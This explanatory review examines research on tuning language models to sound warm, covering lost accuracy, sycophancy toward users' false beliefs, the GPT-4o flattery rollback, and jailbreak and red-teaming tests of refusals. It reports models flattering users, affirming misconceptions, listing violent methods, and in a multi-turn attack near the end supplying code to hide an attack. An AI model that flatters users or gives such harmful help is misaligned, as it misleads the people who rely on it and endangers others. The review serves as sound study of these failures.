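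About eight months later, the researchers had interviewers telephone the participants for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion poll, which included a short personality questionnaire. Sixty-six people answered. The more agreeable they were, the higher the shocks they had given, with a correlation of .26 (p = .039). For conscientiousness, the trait of being dutiful and organized, the correlation was .34. Extraversion, neuroticism and openness were not clearly related to obedience. Agreeableness and conscientiousness still predicted obedience when the researchers analysed all five traits together.

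This result is striking because the questionnaire measures agreeableness by asking people how well adjectives such as "warm", "kind" and "sympathetic", as well as "cooperative", describe them. People who described themselves in these terms went further in hurting a stranger who was begging them to stop. Bègue and colleagues suggest that agreeable people avoid violating norms or upsetting others. In the studio, participants had to upset either the stranger or the host, who was standing in front of them.

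But the evidence is thin. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from .03 to .47, so the true relationship could be anywhere from almost zero to fairly strong. About three-quarters of the people in the combined groups obeyed to the end, so the result depends heavily on the 15 or so who stopped. The researchers also measured personality after the experiment. They think the experience is unlikely to have changed such stable traits, but someone who remembers shocking a screaming man might well want to describe himself as kind.

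The situation also seems to have mattered more than personality. When the host left the stage early on, only 28% of participants continued to the end, although that group had just seven people.

Other tests have not confirmed the link with agreeableness. In an experiment that Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange published in 2012, a researcher asked students to write a statement encouraging friends to join a frightening study of sensory deprivation. Roughly three-quarters did so, and their scores on standard personality measures did not distinguish them from those who refused. This request seems closer to a harmful prompt than the one in Milgram's experiment, since the students had to write persuasive text that could get someone else hurt.

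*Neuroticism and Negative Affect Influence the Reluctance to Engage in Destructive Obedience*, by Zeigler-Hill, Southard and Archer, reports an experiment on 33 students in the United States that replaced the electric shocks with blasts of noise. The most reluctant to obey were emotionally stable students who felt especially bad during the session. Another Milgram-style experiment at the same university, with 39 students, found no meaningful association between any personality trait and whether students obeyed. Hardly any refused, so the researchers also looked at how much urging each student needed. Agreeableness did not predict this either, but conscientious students needed more urging, the opposite of what the French result would suggest. Both American samples were too small to rule out a correlation of .26.

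Sympathy for a victim may not be enough to make people stop following harmful instructions. When Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's obedience experiment in 2009, people who scored high on empathic concern tended to voice reluctance sooner, but they were no more likely to refuse to continue.

### Helping, obeying and doing harm

Willingness to help, to obey and to do harm on request are separate dispositions. A neighbour who offers to carry someone's shopping may still refuse an order from her employer. A soldier who polishes his boots on command may refuse to fire on a crowd. Someone who lies to the police at a friend's request does harm without any authority being involved. A single experiment can involve more than one of these dispositions, as Milgram's did by combining obedience with harm.

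Studies have shown only that good mood makes people more willing to help, including by granting harmless requests, and even that effect varies with the task. Most of the evidence on obedience concerns personality. Zeigler-Hill and colleagues observed distress in reluctant students, which hints that feeling bad might help people resist an order. But they did not induce the distress, and the students may have felt it because they were struggling with what the experimenter wanted them to do.

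The findings on mood and harm conflict. Isen and Levin's students were less willing to annoy other people after receiving cookies. But *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes two studies in which American students judged whether various actions were acceptable while listening to happy or neutral music. The judgments of those who heard happy music depended less on whether an action broke a moral rule. Of the findings in the mood research, this one most directly supports the worry about harmful requests. However, the students were judging imaginary cases, and nobody asked them to do anything.

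## What warmth tuning does to accuracy and agreement with users

Researchers can test the effects of warmth more cleanly in language models than in people, because they can copy a model, train the copy to sound warmer, and ask both versions the same questions. Ibrahim and colleagues did this in the Oxford study, which provides the main evidence that warmth makes models less accurate and more likely to agree with users.

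Ibrahim and colleagues reasoned differently from the mood researchers. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, and Ibrahim's team suspected that models learn this habit from human writing, along with the warm wording that tends to accompany it. On this view, a warm model gives worse answers because it avoids contradicting people, not because it examines their messages less carefully.

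### How the Oxford researchers made models warmer

The researchers started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. They filtered out obscene material, sorted the rest into six kinds (refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and other), and drew equally from each, which gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 chatbot replies. They included refusals so that the training would not teach models to stop refusing. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite every reply in a warmer style, and checked 50 of the rewrites by hand.

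The researchers trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself. The number before "b" is the model's size in billions of weights. Warmth, measured with GPT-2, rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its copy after two passes.

They also had people rate the replies, and the raters found the tuned models warmer. This check matters because the automatic score is a poor guide to some related qualities. Shi and colleagues found that it matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance.

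Both versions of each model then answered four sets of questions. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. MedQA consists of medical exam problems, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative ("My brother, a 15-year-old..."). They used 500 questions from each of these three sets. The fourth set had 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation.

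GPT-4o marked the answers. Two of the researchers also marked a sample of 235, and its marks matched one researcher's 90% of the time and the other's 86%. The marking was lenient, since an answer passed if any part of it matched the correct one, so vagueness alone did not make an answer wrong.

### How many more mistakes the warm models made

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets:

| Questions | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
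|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, the researchers estimated that the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set, so the relative increase averaged about 60%.

Some of these mistakes involved going along with a dubious idea. When asked whether the moon landings were real, one warm model said there were "lots of differing opinions". Other mistakes had nothing to do with pleasing the user. Warm GPT-4o named the Second World War as the deadliest war that the United States had stayed out of, then added that the country had played a significant role in it.

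*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* excludes replies in which a model declined to answer, except on the disinformation questions, where declining counted as correct. This slightly complicates the medical results for the two Llama models, because the paper's figures show that the original versions declined about 5% of medical questions and the warm versions almost none. If those questions were unusually hard, attempting them lowered the warm versions' scores. The other three models show no such shift.

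Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark to each question to test whether the user's situation mattered. Some remarks expressed happiness, sadness or anger. Others expressed closeness to the model, admiration for it or superiority over it, or made the answer sound important or trivial. Sadness had the largest effect. Remarks like "I'm feeling down about everything lately" widened the gap between warm and original models from 7.43 points to 11.9. Admiration narrowed it to 5.24 points. Happiness, anger and closeness made no clear difference.

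The result for sadness fits the idea that warm models have learned to spare people's feelings. It has no parallel in the research on mood and persuasion, which studied the mood of the person judging a message, whereas here the person sending the message was sad.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The study's abstract reports that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. Detailed results in the earlier version clarify how the figures relate. They cover 18 conditions for each of the five models, pairing every kind of personal remark, or none, with the presence or absence of a false belief. Errors rose by 10 points or more in about a third of these combinations, nearly all of them with Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b. Accuracy fell most, from 77% to 49%, when Qwen-32b answered a sad user who also stated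 a false belief. At the other extreme, Llama-8b lost only a quarter of a point on plain questions. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, typically lost between 2 and 8 points.

"10 to 30 points" describes the more severe cases, so the average is a better typical figure. The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) changed the wording to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". This turns a difference in points into a relative increase, and it understates the average relative increase of 60%.

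### Agreement with false beliefs

Both the original and the warm models made more mistakes when the user stated a wrong answer as an opinion, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. The difference was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

Only part of the 11 points reflects sycophancy, because the warm models already made more mistakes when the user expressed no opinion. The earlier version gives both figures, and subtracting one from the other isolates the additional effect of the user's belief:

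$$11.0 - 7.6 = 3.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

On questions without a personal remark, adding a false belief widened the gap between warm and original versions by about 5 points for Llama-8b, 3.5 for Qwen-32b and 2.7 for GPT-4o, but did not widen it for Llama-70b or Mistral-Small. Warmth tuning therefore seems to have made models more sycophantic on average, though this effect was smaller than the general loss of accuracy. The researchers' other headline figure, that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs, is a relative increase and appears to include the general rise in errors.

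### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can cause damage unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked the warm models for it. These models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. General damage therefore seems unlikely to explain the results, at least in the larger models.

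Reply length also explains little of the increase in errors. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But after adjusting for length, warmth tuning still raised the error rate by 6.99 percentage points.

The most important check was cold tuning, which the researchers applied to Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold versions made fewer errors than the warm versions in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. Evidently, training on these conversations did not by itself make the three models less accurate.

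The two kinds of training may have differed in more than warmth. The instructions for the cold rewrites specified concise, direct and efficient replies as well as neutral ones, and a model trained to answer directly may score better for that reason alone. Llama-70b's results suggest such an effect, since cold tuning raised its accuracy on plain questions from 78% to 85%. If cold tuning had only left out the warmth, accuracy should have stayed about the same. The researchers also had to use a gentler training setting for the cold version of GPT-4o than for the warm one, which makes that comparison less even.

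The warm rewrites also validated the user's feelings, so they differed in more than tone. The choice of conversations may also have taught the model to defer to users. The researchers identified "refusals" by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", which would also catch a chatbot apologizing after a user corrected it. In one example from the earlier version, warm Mistral-Small answered a trivia question by apologizing for an earlier mix-up and thanking the user for "setting me straight", although the user had corrected nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies could differ in more than warmth.

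Finally, they tried making Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o warmer with a system prompt. The effects were weaker and less consistent. Qwen-32b lost about 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70b gained about 4 points on plain questions, and its largest loss was under 4 points, when the user was sad and held a false belief.

Shi and colleagues found similarly mixed results with the same kind of prompt. GPT-4o mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 39% to 65% in mathematics but halved in medical reasoning. They suspect that the long prompt happened to help Llama organize its calculations. Features of a system prompt other than its tone can evidently change a model's answers.

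### A control with no change of tone

The Oxford researchers never trained a model on the same conversations with the replies left as they were. Shi and colleagues supplied this control in October 2026. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three small models on the original replies or on warm rewrites. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost:

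| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B: original replies / warm | Qwen3-8B: original replies / warm | DeepSeek-R1: original replies / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 9 / 9 | 9 / 6 | 3 / 2 |
| TriviaQA | 2 / 6 | 5 / 9 | 14 / 5 |
| MedQA | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 10 / 9 |

On average, the models lost about 6 points either way. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a mismatch between rambling chat conversations and short factual questions, not warmth. When they trained models on warm replies to questions closer to those in the tests, accuracy on these three sets barely changed.

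This is a serious challenge to the Oxford result, but both results may hold for the models tested. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models, which extra training may damage more easily. In the Oxford cold-tuning check, which covered larger models, the extra training did little harm. Two of the three test sets in the table were also multiple-choice in the newer experiment, whereas the Oxford models answered in free text, where a warm manner has more room to affect what a model tells the user.

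In the newer results, all three models still did worse on a test of honesty under pressure after the better-matched warm training, losing 9 to 23 points. Versions trained to be warm only where it suited the task did better in every case, but the test had only 125 questions.

The newer experiment cannot show whether warmth increases sycophancy. Before any extra training, the three models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time on its test, which left little room to measure an increase.

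### Agreeable characters

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, took another approach and had 13 small models play characters who were more or less agreeable. They wrote 275 short character descriptions, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and used them as system prompts. They measured each character's agreeableness by having the model fill in a 40-item personality questionnaire about the character. They then gave every character 4,950 opinions, each ending with a question such as "Don't you agree?", and used keywords to score the replies as agreement, partial agreement or disagreement.

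A correlation of 1 would mean that agreement rose in perfect step with a character's agreeableness:

| Model | Correlation | Agreement with no character | Average agreement in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .87 | 36% | 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | .85 | 12% | 6% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | .80 | 17% | 4% |
| Phi-4 Mini | .68 | 36% | 14% |
| LFM2 2.6B | .64 | 32% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | .57 | 46% | 29% |
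| SmolLM3 3B | .42 | 41% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .40 | 40% | 32% |
| MiniCPM4 8B | .22 | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | .01 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −.20 | 37% | 59% |
| Yi 6B | −.29 | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −.48 | 39% | 40% |

Nine of the thirteen models agreed with users more when they played more agreeable characters. Of the other four, Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything whatever character it played, and GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, agreed less when its character was more agreeable.

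However, the last two columns show that playing a character reduced agreement on average in all nine models with a positive correlation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the strongest correlation, almost every character agreed with users less than the model did with no character. Shah and colleagues suggest that a definite character helps a model resist when a user presses an opinion on it. An agreeable persona may therefore be more sycophantic than a disagreeable one but still less sycophantic than the plain assistant.

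The experiment is also better evidence about agreeableness than about warmth. The questionnaire combined sympathy and altruism with trust and cooperation, and its cooperation items measure a preference for avoiding conflict. A model playing someone who avoids conflict would probably agree more often because it is following the description. Shah and colleagues did not report whether sympathetic characters who were comfortable with conflict agreed as readily. Since the prompts asked for opinions, agreement was also not necessarily a mistake.

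### When the user is emotional

The Oxford finding about sad users raises the question of whether emotion in a user's message affects models that haven't been tuned for warmth. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, added expressions of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to prompts for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy on factual questions hardly changed, and the largest difference was a rise from 91% to 93%.

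Patel and colleagues also report that joyful and encouraging prompts made the model more sycophantic, but this result is weak. They measured sycophancy by asking GPT-4o mini which of two replies was more positive, without checking whether the praise was deserved. Joyful and encouraging wording made the model's feedback more positive when the model had written the wording, but encouragement written by people made feedback on mathematics and poems slightly less positive. GPT-4o mini also wrote most of the emotional wording and answered the prompts, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

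In a larger test, Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after the questions in 1,664 test items, then gave them to Llama and DeepSeek models with and without extra training. The remarks made every version more honest under pressure, by 5 to 24 points, and slightly less sycophantic, but made most versions worse at medical reasoning. The untuned Llama model's score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed distressed users to crisis services without answering their question.

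Happy remarks from users produced the lowest share of safe replies to harmful requests, or tied for the lowest, in all six versions. For the untuned Llama model, the share fell by 6.5 points. This is weak evidence that cheerful users get more harmful help, but it concerns the user's mood rather than the model's warmth.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of a sycophantic chatbot is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

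The update had included changes to the model's default personality. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its later account, the company said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward in training. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

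OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update early liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that the trade-off between warmth and accuracy already affects real products. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that, because the company changed several things at once and did not report measuring warmth separately. Rewarding a model for pleasing users could make it both warmer and more sycophantic without either causing the other. Stanford (2026) describes a study in *Science* which found that people prefer sycophantic models, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how training can amplify such a preference.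 Sycophancy increases when agreeable replies are overrepresented among high-reward replies. This mechanism doesn't require a warm tone. The rollback is therefore poor evidence about warmth, though it is good evidence that training on user approval can produce sycophancy and that a developer can miss it.

OpenAI reported a different result for its next attempt at a friendlier tone. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 warmer with small touches such as "Good question", and said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The announcement gave no figures, and Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that it did not explain how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. If the claim is right, a slight increase in warmth need not make a model more sycophantic.

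### Newer models

The strongest model in the Oxford study was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, far behind the best models of late 2026. *FIGS* (2026) reports tests of eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 multi-turn conversations. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Seven of the eight failed to acknowledge a user's feelings appropriately in at most 5.5% of the conversations designed to test this.

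A system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them more likely to neglect the user's feelings. In a smaller test with four models, a prompt that asked for accuracy but explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two.

This is roughly the reverse of the Oxford experiment, since the researchers asked for accuracy and observed what happened to warmth. Tone and agreement still seem connected in current models, although testing with a system prompt provides less evidence than retraining would about how deep the connection goes. In the other two models, the prompt that allowed warmth did not increase neglect of users' feelings.

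## What warmth tuning does to refusals

There is less evidence on refusals than on accuracy, and the results of the two main experiments appear to conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Cheung and Yang, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, write that warmth tuning "weakens adversarial safety", meaning it makes models easier to jailbreak. Their results support this for some models and contradict it for others, and their method of counting refusals is sensitive to tone.

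### The Oxford test

The Oxford researchers gave all five models harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, before and after warmth tuning. Each model's refusal rate stayed about the same.

GPT-4o scored each reply by judging whether it started to answer the request or showed willingness to. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that two of the researchers checked these scores on 235 replies from warm and original models. GPT-4o agreed with each researcher 92% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 98% of the time. GPT-4o should recognize a gentle refusal as a refusal because it judges what a reply does instead of searching for set phrases. But it could miss a small change in refusals because its error rate is around 8%.

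The training data probably helped the warm models keep refusing. About a sixth of the conversations came from the refusal category, but that category also contained ordinary apologies, so fewer than a sixth were refusals. The rewriting instructions preserved the content of each reply, so the models were trained on some refusals that were warmer but still clear. A developer who trained a companion app only on sympathetic conversations would not get this protection.

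AdvBench is also a fairly easy test. Its requests are blunt, with no cover story and no sympathetic user, so a model that refuses anything is likely to refuse them. They are unlike the distraught man's request for his former partner's address, where sympathy could plausibly affect the decision. The Oxford result is good evidence that warmth tuning need not stop a model from refusing openly harmful requests, but much weaker evidence about borderline or disguised ones.

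### Warm and untuned models compared

Cheung and Yang studied four small models of 3 to 8 billion weights. They were mainly interested in a remedy that involves training on conversations with disagreeable users, and their significance tests compare that remedy with ordinary warmth tuning. Determining whether warmth tuning itself weakens refusal requires comparing the warm models with the untuned ones. Cheung and Yang published the figures for this comparison but did not test them for significance.

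Their second experiment is the closest match to the Oxford study. They took conversations from the same public collection, used the Oxford instructions to rewrite the chatbot's replies, and trained on 3,231 examples. They then gave the models two sets of prompts. One was the 300 harmful instructions used for the jailbreak rate. The other was a red-teaming set, meaning prompts written to probe a model for weaknesses, with 100 plain harmful requests and 165 that used tricks such as persuasion or storytelling. Lower figures are safer in both cases:

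| Model | Jailbreak rate: untuned / warm | Change (points) | Red-teaming, harmful replies: untuned / warm | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0% / 51.7% | +13.7 | 67.2% / 76.6% | +9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% / 49.0% | +8.7 | 78.5% / 32.1% | −46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% / 36.0% | −24.7 | 78.1% / 78.1% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7% / 56.3% | −39.3 | 87.9% / 82.3% | −5.7 |

Only SmolLM3 became less safe on both tests. Qwen became less safe on one and far safer on the other. Averaged over the four models, the jailbreak rate fell from about 59% to 48% after warmth tuning, the opposite of what one would expect from Cheung and Yang's general claim.

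That average is misleading because the untuned Llama already answered nearly every harmful instruction. Cheung and Yang found only 54 refusals among its replies to AdvBench. They list the Qwen and Mistral models as "Instruct" versions, the usual label for models trained to follow instructions, but list Llama without that label. If they used the version without chat training, training it on almost any chatbot conversations might have taught it to refuse more. Without Llama, the average jailbreak rate barely changes, from 46.3% to 45.6%, with two models getting worse and one getting better.

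When Cheung and Yang's own significance test is applied to these pairs, SmolLM3's increase passes easily and Mistral's decrease passes by a wider margin. Qwen's increase has a p-value of about .03, which misses the stricter threshold of .0125 that they set because they tested four models. If the scores are accurate, sampling error therefore doesn't explain why the models changed in opposite directions.

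The changes in jailbreak rates also don't match how much warmth each model gained. Llama and Mistral gained the most by the GPT-2 measure (.030 and .028), and their jailbreak rates fell. Qwen and SmolLM3 gained less (.012 and .008), and theirs rose. This is the opposite of what one would expect if warmth itself eroded refusal, though four models are too few to establish a pattern.

Cheung and Yang also break down Llama's jailbreak rate by type of harm, and they label this breakdown as part of the matched experiment. The label appears to be wrong. Each of the ten categories has 30 prompts, so the average across categories must equal the overall rate:

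| Column in the breakdown | Average of the ten categories | Llama's overall rate in the matched experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| Warmth tuning | 89.7% | 56.3% |
| Their remedy | 51.3% | 27.7% |

The averages exactly match Llama's results in the first experiment, which used different training data. The column for warmth tuning therefore seems to show a model trained on EmpatheticDialogues, a set of conversations between people. Anyone relying on that column would conclude that warmth-tuned Llama still answered about 90% of harmful requests, but the rate in the matched experiment was 56%. The error doesn't affect the overall rates, but it leaves the matched experiment without a breakdown by type of harm.

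### Training on emotional conversations

The first experiment contains the largest increases. Cheung and Yang trained each model on 1,431 examples from one of several sources. EmpatheticDialogues consists of people responding to one another's emotional experiences, and ESConv consists of emotional-support conversations. They prepared a third set, which they call "Lahnala-style", by following earlier research on empathy and toxic language. The jailbreak rates were:

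| Model | Untuned | EmpatheticDialogues | ESConv | Lahnala-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36.7% | 59.0% | 41.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 75.0% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7% | 88.3% | 44.3% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.3% | 89.7% | 84.7% | 88.7% |

Training on EmpatheticDialogues raised every model's rate by at least 22 points, except Llama's. In red-teaming, the same training raised the share of harmful replies by smaller amounts, 4.5 points for Qwen, 12.1 for SmolLM3 and 16.2 for Mistral, and left Llama's at 97.0%. Training on ESConv raised the share by 2.6 points for Qwen, 9.4 for SmolLM3 and 0.4 for Mistral, and lowered it by 6.4 for Llama.

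This experiment trained models on conversations between people, whereas the warmth tuning discussed so far used chatbot replies rewritten to sound warmer. Someone consoling a friend about a lost job has no dangerous request to refuse and doesn't begin sentences with "As an AI". Training on such conversations could make a model sound kinder while weakening its habits as an assistant, including its standard way of refusing. Results from the two best-known sources also suggest that sympathy alone was not responsible. Both contain sympathetic conversations, but training on EmpatheticDialogues raised Mistral's jailbreak rate by 29 points, while training on ESConv lowered it by 15.

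The third experiment returned to warmth tuning, this time with 1,000 examples from MentalChat-16K, a collection of mental-health conversations:

| Model | Jailbreak rate: untuned / warm | Red-teaming, harmful replies: untuned / warm |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 39.3% / 25.0% | 67.2% / 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% / 74.0% | 78.5% / 86.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.3% / 61.0% | 78.1% / 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3% / 60.7% | 87.9% / 83.4% |

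SmolLM3, the only model that had become less safe on both tests in the matched experiment, became safer on both this time. The two warmth-tuning experiments give 16 comparisons between a warm model and its untuned original. The rate of harmful answers rose in seven, fell in eight and did not change in one. Without Llama, the rate rose in seven and fell in four. That weakly supports Cheung and Yang's claim, but only Qwen's jailbreak rate rose clearly in both experiments.

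Even Qwen's increase is hard to interpret, because its score varied without any tuning. The untuned model's jailbreak rate was 40.0% in the first experiment, 40.3% in the second and 51.0% in the third. Cheung and Yang describe a single set of 300 prompts, and they had the models choose the most probable next word every time, so an unchanged model should give nearly the same answers. The rise of almost 11 points between the second and third experiments is larger than Qwen's increase after warmth tuning in the matched experiment. Untuned Llama's red-teaming result also varied, from 97.0% in the first experiment to 87.9% in the others. Something other than the training must have changed between experiments, so a change of about ten points in these tables is weak evidence of an effect.

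### How tone can distort the score

Cheung and Yang detect refusals by searching each reply for about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". They count a reply with none of these phrases as a successful jailbreak, and they score the red-teaming prompts on a similar principle. This method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it depends on wording, which warmth tuning changes.

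Suppose a model answers 120 of 300 harmful prompts and refuses the other 180, a jailbreak rate of 40%. After warmth tuning it makes the same decisions, but 60 of its refusals now use wording that is not on the detector's list of refusal phrases, such as "Let's find a safer way through this together." The detector finds only 120 refusals and counts the other 180 replies as jailbreaks. The measured rate rises to 60%, although the model answers no more harmful prompts than before.

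The opposite error is also possible. A warm model might begin with "I'm sorry you've had such an awful week" and then provide the harmful help. The detector would count the reply as a refusal because it contains "I'm sorry". If this happened in 60 of the 120 harmful answers, the measured rate would fall from 40% to 20%, again with no change in the model's decisions.

If $J$ is the true jailbreak rate, $m$ is the share of refusals that the detector misses, and $f$ is the share of harmful answers that it mistakes for refusals, then

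$$\text{measured rate} = J(1 - f) + (1 - J)m$$

Warmth tuning is likely to change both $m$ and $f$. More indirect refusals raise $m$, and more sympathetic openings raise $f$, so it is hard to say in advance whether the method makes warm models look more dangerous or safer than they are. The errors would matter less if $m$ and $f$ stayed the same, because the measured rate, though still wrong, would move in the same direction as the true rate as long as the detector did better than chance.

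When Cheung and Yang asked a model trained with their remedy for help with serious violence, it replied, "I'm really sorry, but I'm not quite sure what you mean", and invited the user to explain. They present this as a warm refusal. But the word "really" keeps the reply from matching "I'm sorry", and it does not contain "I cannot" or "As an AI", so the detector would count it as a jailbreak unless it matches another phrase on the list.

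*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), a study of attacks that alter how a model reads text, reports that a phrase detector missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. The detector missed the most where it reported the fewest refusals, so it exaggerated the differences between models. The researchers therefore relied on the order of the models and not on the size of the gaps. If warmth tuning raised $m$ from 7% to 30.5% in a model with a true jailbreak rate of 40%, the measured rate would rise from about 44% to 58%, an increase as large as SmolLM3's in the matched experiment.

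*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of models that wrongly refuse to help cybersecurity workers, used a refusal detector that agreed with the majority of three human readers on 80% of 200 replies. The detector counted more refusals than the readers did.

Tone also seems to affect keyword counts in the Oxford researchers' data. They used keywords to find replies in which a model declined a factual question, though not for AdvBench. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that, across all five models, the number of replies flagged this way rose from 87 to 385 on TriviaQA after warmth tuning and fell from 1,473 to 296 on MedQA. Some of these changes may be real, but trivia questions give a model little reason to refuse, and the phrase list included "I can't", which would match a friendly remark such as "I can't believe how many people forget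 this one!"

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends the use of phrase detectors. It cites a comparison in which three human readers' judgments closely matched a detector's on harmless questions that a model might wrongly refuse, and it argues that a detector's results are easier to reproduce than a commercial AI judge's. However, it acknowledges that detectors depend on standard refusal wording, which models without chat training do not reliably produce. On one such model, the detector found refusals in 0.4% of replies, while an AI judge that assesses content found them in 3.2%. Warmth tuning also moves a model away from standard wording, though in a different way, so the same caution should apply.

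AI judges also make mistakes. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, a person reread 56 replies that an AI judge had marked as unsafe and found that only 39 gave harmful help. Of the rest, seven were refusals, nine strayed from the request and one was garbled. Using both a phrase detector and an AI judge is a sensible precaution. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports every result both ways, using a detector with 30 phrases. The researchers warn that the detector can miss creative or implicit refusals and can misread replies that include a refusal phrase but comply anyway.

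Some of the harmful compliance that Cheung and Yang report is real. In one of their examples, a warmth-tuned model responds to an openly violent request by reassuring the user of its support and listing methods. The example doesn't show that warmth tuning caused the compliance, because Cheung and Yang compare the reply only with one produced using their remedy. The untuned model might also have complied.

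### Lighter and heavier training

The Oxford and Hong Kong results may differ partly because the researchers trained their models differently. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. Ibrahim and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 for their four open models and tested them after two passes through the data. Cheung and Yang used 0.0002, 20 times as high, and trained for up to five passes. Cheung and Yang also used smaller models than most of the Oxford ones and compressed the weights to save memory.

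Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless, as *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, and heavier training gives a model more opportunity to lose behaviors that are absent from the new data. The Oxford models may have kept refusing because the training was light, because the data included refusals, or both. Cheung and Yang say their own source data contained no explicit refusals. They also balanced the conversations by type, as the Oxford researchers did, so it is unclear how much the two datasets differed in the refusals they contained.

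Both findings could therefore be correct. Gentle warmth tuning that includes refusals may not change how a model responds to blunt requests, while heavier tuning may make it more or less likely to refuse them. A direct test would train one model under both settings and have people score the replies without knowing which version produced them.

### Longer conversations

Nearly all of these tests use a single prompt, but people talk to warm chatbots at length, and someone seeking harmful help can work up to the request gradually. Warmth could matter more in a long conversation, since a refusal after twenty friendly messages would disrupt more rapport than a refusal at the start, but it could also make no difference.

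Cheung and Yang tested multi-turn attacks only in a small pilot. They ran 50 on each of two models, one tuned for warmth and one trained with their remedy, and an AI judge scored the results. Three attacks succeeded against the warm model (6%) and one against the other (2%). Cheung and Yang say these numbers are too small for a statistical conclusion. They also didn't report results for an untuned model, so the pilot cannot show whether warmth tuning made the attacks more effective.

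In the published example, the user starts with an innocent question about a security tool and works up to asking for code that would help an attack go unnoticed. The warm model supplies the code on the fifth turn. No single step is very alarming, which is probably why this approach can succeed where a blunt request fails.

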